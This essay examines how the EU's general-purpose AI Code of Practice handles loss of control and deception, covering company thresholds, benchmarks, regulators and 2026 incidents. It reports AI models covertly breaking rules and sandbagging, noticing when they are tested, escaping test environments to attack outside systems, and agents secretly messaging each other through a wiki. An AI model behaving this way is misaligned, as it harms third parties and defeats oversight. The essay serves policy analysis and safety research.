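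Anthropic combined the two approaches by using a capability threshold to trigger work, much of it on the model's propensities. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when it signed the Code, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

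| Company and date | What the threshold measures | Number | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Lies under pressure on MASK | Below 50 per cent | Propensity |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Stealth and situational awareness | None; two described levels | Capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement | Progress in a fifth of the time, at the "Critical" level | Capability |
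| Anthropic, May 2025 | Automating a junior researcher's work | None | Capability, followed by a case about misaligned goals |

A regulator can't use these criteria to tell which of the four companies is the most cautious, because they measure different things. xAI might release a model because it lied in only 45 per cent of the MASK cases, while Google DeepMind might release the same model because it was bad at stealth, and OpenAI because it was mediocre at research engineering. None of these results would show that the model reports honestly on its own safety tests.

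### Whether tests exist

In August 2025, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues published *Bench-2-CoP*, the first systematic attempt to answer this. They collected 194,955 questions from widely used public benchmarks. After validating a language model as a judge for the task, they had it decide which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tested. Then they added up the results to see how well the benchmarks covered each systemic risk.

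The questions clustered around a few propensities. In the first version of the paper, 53.7 per cent concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 28.9 per cent concerned discriminatory bias. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Coverage was 0.4 per cent for loss of control as a whole and 0.8 per cent for cyber offence.

This is good evidence that a company can't meet the Code by running the usual benchmarks, but weaker evidence that nobody can test for loss of control. Counting questions favours subjects that suit short questions, and no one would test self-replication with multiple choice. An exercise in which a model has to rent a server and install itself there may take hours but would count as one item.

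Exercises like that already existed. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests replication capabilities with 86 tasks that cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. The best models succeeded at many of the separate steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. A month later, Google DeepMind published five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, and found no concerning levels of either capability in the models of the time.

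The most relevant work on propensities came out a month after *Bench-2-CoP*. Apollo Research and OpenAI built 26 evaluations of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They then trained models to reason about an anti-deception policy before acting. After this training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

The researchers acknowledged that the improvement is hard to interpret. The trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the fall may reflect models getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic had the same difficulty that autumn, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. To follow the Code's rule on minimising deception during evaluations,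 companies would have to solve a problem that the best-equipped laboratories had not solved.

The AI Office has also tried to buy expertise. In 2025 it called for tenders, worth about €9 million, for technical assistance on AI safety. One lot covers loss of control. Another covers the safety and security of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools, according to the European Commission. The Office also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

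Official methods still seem to be at an early stage. On 23 November 2026, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office discussed how to scope its initial work on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). That was nearly 16 months after companies had to start assessing the risk.

### What should count as a loss of control

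One reason for the slow progress is that people use the term "loss of control" for very different events. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research graded these events by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts in their *Loss of Control Playbook* of November 2025. A "deviation" causes too little harm to count as a loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control is serious, but people can still contain it or recover from it, perhaps with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent.

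The Code does not grade loss of control as Apollo's scale does. It defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which covers a brief, minor incident as well as the permanent end of human control. The company considers the probability and severity of harm only later, when it analyses the risk. Apollo's scale would help a company decide which scenarios deserve the most work, but it would also make it easy to label every incident so far a "deviation", its lowest grade.

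In the playbook, Stix and colleagues recommend focusing less, for now, on what happens inside the model and more on controlling where people deploy it, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do with them. An operator can apply such controls today, for example by revoking a password, without waiting for a reliable test of deception. But customers pay for agents with broad permissions, so following the advice becomes more expensive as agents become more useful.

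The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since offered another definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as humans being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. "Constrain" applies more clearly than the Code's "modify" to a model that breaks out of its test environment, and "system", unlike the Code's wording, includes the tools and permissions around the model. The two texts are not entirely independent, since Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and was one of the Code's Chairs.

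### Guidance, staff and new powers

Signatories and the AI Office can discuss questions of interpretation in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission describes its purpose as making Signatories apply the Code coherently. The Taskforce could settle, for instance, whether a false test report that hurt nobody counts as deceiving "in harmful ways". So far it has published rules of procedure and a list of members, but no guidance on deception or loss of control.

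The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, is the most detailed official interpretation of any part of the safety chapter. It covers Commitment 8, which requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The study also adds a checklist and compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries.

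If the team that owns a model also decides whether its test results are trustworthy, it has a reason not to look for sandbagging. A separate assurance role makes someone outside that team responsible for looking.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address and mentions public concern about AI "acting outside human control". At about the same time, the AI Office opened a confidential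 whistleblower channel, which the Chairs had asked for a year earlier.

The Chairs had also asked for a safety unit of 100 people within a total staff of 200. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small group to read several companies' Model Reports and challenge their tests.

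The scientific panel makes up for some of this. According to the European Commission's list, its 60 members include many people who shaped the Code or argued about it. They include Bengio and Samwald, who chaired two of the working groups; former Vice-Chair Markus Anderljung; Miles Brundage, who wanted a shorter list of risks; and Charlotte Stix of the *Loss of Control Playbook*. These experts can tell the AI Office what the entries were meant to do, though they may be slower than outsiders to notice the entries' flaws.

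The Code's text has not changed since July 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the rules for providers of the most capable models.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had compared loss of control to science fiction in 2025. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

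The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the OpenAI case combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In Bengio's words, "all three came together in a real system". The panel also attributed the incident to people overlooking basic cybersecurity practices, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident doesn't prove that the worst scenarios are likely, but it is now hard for a company to argue that it can't foresee a model leaving its test environment and harming someone else's systems.

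Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in is a harder legal question. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, according to Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But 高 reported that Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

Article 2(8) of the Act complicates incident reporting because it exempts the "research, testing and development" of models before they reach the market. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the most consequential AI security incident so far outside the reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, writing in Lawfare, disagreed about this incident but warned that future ones might not be reportable. Herbosch sits on the AI Office's scientific panel.

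The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, noted that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties for it under the Act, which may explain how both could be nearly right. That argument would not have been available if only unreleased models had been involved.

The exemption might also not apply because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) noted. It is unclear whether this excludes a supposedly contained test that spills over into real systems. On one reading, the test became a real-world test when the models reached Hugging Face. On another, the exemption depends on what the company was doing rather than on what its models did, and OpenAI never decided to test anything in the real world. The first reading serves the purpose of the rules much better. Under the second, a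 company would escape the duty to report because its containment had failed.

The Code can't enlarge the Act's duties, so signing it doesn't determine whether a Signatory has a duty to report. When that duty applies, the Code sets the deadlines. A Signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health.

Those deadlines came up again in September. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company then filed an incident report with the EU, though nobody has specified which obligation it was filed under.

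This is probably the closest match so far between an event and the Code's vocabulary. A Signatory attributed one of the listed propensities to its own product, and agents coordinating through a website that nobody was watching is at least a sign of evading oversight. But the reporting rules depend on harm, and the harm was small. OpenAI's leadership had also known about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. If one of the Code's deadlines applied, the date OpenAI told the AI Office would matter a good deal.

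### Requests for information and possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions ranged from cybersecurity to copyright. Virkkunen later listed three safety topics: security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the security topic included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

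OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as a first test of the rules. The scientific panel, which had held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October, contributed questions. The AI Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

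The European Commission calls these events "loss-of-control incidents", even though OpenAI could presumably still retrain its models and shut them down. The Commission seems to read the Code's "or" literally, so that failing to direct a model reliably counts as loss of control.

According to the news outlet Rapporteur, as relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question is the most closely related to deception. Several companies rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, and Google DeepMind built its two levels partly around such monitoring. If the reasoning becomes unreadable or unreliable, a company may have to revise its case that the risk is acceptable, even if the model's test scores haven't changed.

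Virkkunen has consistently said that the law needs no amendment. In June 2026, before the break-ins became public, she told Axios that the Act already covers AI agents (*5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). In October she called the rules adequate for rogue agents too, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawmakers and legal experts doubt this because of the testing exemption.

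Others think the weak point is verification. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, The Future Society and two other organisations, with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the Code fully. They noted, fairly, that the Code's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results.

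By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

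Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Unlike a case about late reporting, this would not require the Commission to show that the break-in was a reportable incident. The Commission could ask what both companies had written about loss of control before the summer, and whether the scenarios they agreed to write when they signed the Code included a model leaving its test environment.
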